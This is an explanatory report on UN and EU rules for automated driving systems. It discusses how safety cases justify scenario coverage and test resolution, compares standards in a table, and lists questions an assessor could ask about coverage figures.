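In June 2026, the United Nations agreed on two sets of common rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers will need audited safety management systems and credible test environments, including simulators. Both regulations require a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under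 the UN regulation, and a designated assessor reviews it under the global one.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on July 30, and they have six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant passages of R185. The safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", including the boundaries of the ODD. Assessors consider the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests, and can reject a safety case if that coverage is insufficient. The quoted passages contain no bin width, coverage percentage or criticality formula, so manufacturers have to propose and defend their own.

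This fits the general approach of the rules. In meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed encouraging manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many. The proposal removed references to statistical methods for determining sample size. Those methods would have given assessors a more concrete basis for comparison.

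Assessors may also want to choose tests themselves. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, would let them request missing scenarios and vary the initial conditions and parameter ranges. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to use wide bins to hide a problem. GRVA (2026), the UN working party on automated vehicles, has since submitted guidance on how to structure the safety case and what evidence manufacturers should supply.

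The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to support their parameter assumptions with evidence, such as recorded traffic or accident data. Parameters for critical scenarios should cover reasonably foreseeable values, even if no database contains them. Authorities "may" assess the results by analyzing coverage and setting minimum thresholds, but the 2022 text gives none. A March 2026 amendment added provisions for automated valet parking and, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), removed limits on the number of vehicles that authorities can approve.

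The Commission's non-binding guidance does not specify a test resolution either. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, call for "sufficient coverage" but offer no method for deriving a list of concrete scenarios from general ones. They explain that manufacturers may choose their own safety metric and acceptance criterion. The regulation's example of a criterion is one death per ten million hours of operation.

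Coverage alone cannot demonstrate such a rate. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, the example would allow at most one fatal cut-in in 47 million, even if nothing else caused a death. In the illustration, even with 98.7% of cut-ins covered, the vehicle would meet an untested combination about every 16 hours.

| Document | Does it prescribe a resolution? | Does it prescribe a criticality measure? |
|---|---|---|
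| ISO 34505 | No, only recommendations on coverage | No, criticality is one example of a criterion |
| ISO 34502 | No, only informative annexes | No, only a yes-or-no definition of critical scenarios |
| ISO 21448 | No | No |
| UN Regulation 185 (pending) | No, the manufacturer must justify its coverage metrics and targets | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No, authorities may set coverage thresholds | No, only a definition of critical scenarios |

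### Questions for an assessor

Since no rule fixes the resolution, an assessor has to judge the manufacturer's reasons for it. The following questions cover the main ways in which a high coverage figure can mislead:

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which conditions are missing? | All parameters and ranges with their sources, including the parameters that engineers merged or dropped |
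| Why does each bin have its width? | The safety measure, the criticality scores, and the rule that converts scores into widths |
| Why did some combinations need no test? | Each exclusion with its physical proof or the authority's consent |
| What does the coverage percentage count? | The weights, every change to the bins, and a list of untested combinations |
| How much do the tests prove? | The measured and required margins for each combination, with the evidence for the slope bounds |
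| Would the tests have revealed a fault? | Expected margins, internal software data, and the share of inserted faults that the tests detected |
| Who checked the resolution, and how? | Results from halved bins, shifted bins and random tests that played no part in the design |
| Do the results apply to the vehicle on sale? | The software and simulator versions for every score and test, and comparisons with real driving |

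If the assessor can request extra tests, the best places for them are in the widest bins, far from existing tests, especially where the manufacturer rated criticality as low without strong evidence. In the illustration with merged bins, one extra test at a gap of 15 m and a closing speed of 12.5 m/s would refute the safety claim. With average reaction and braking, the vehicle needs 19.3 m to avoid a collision, so it would crash in a region with 100% coverage.
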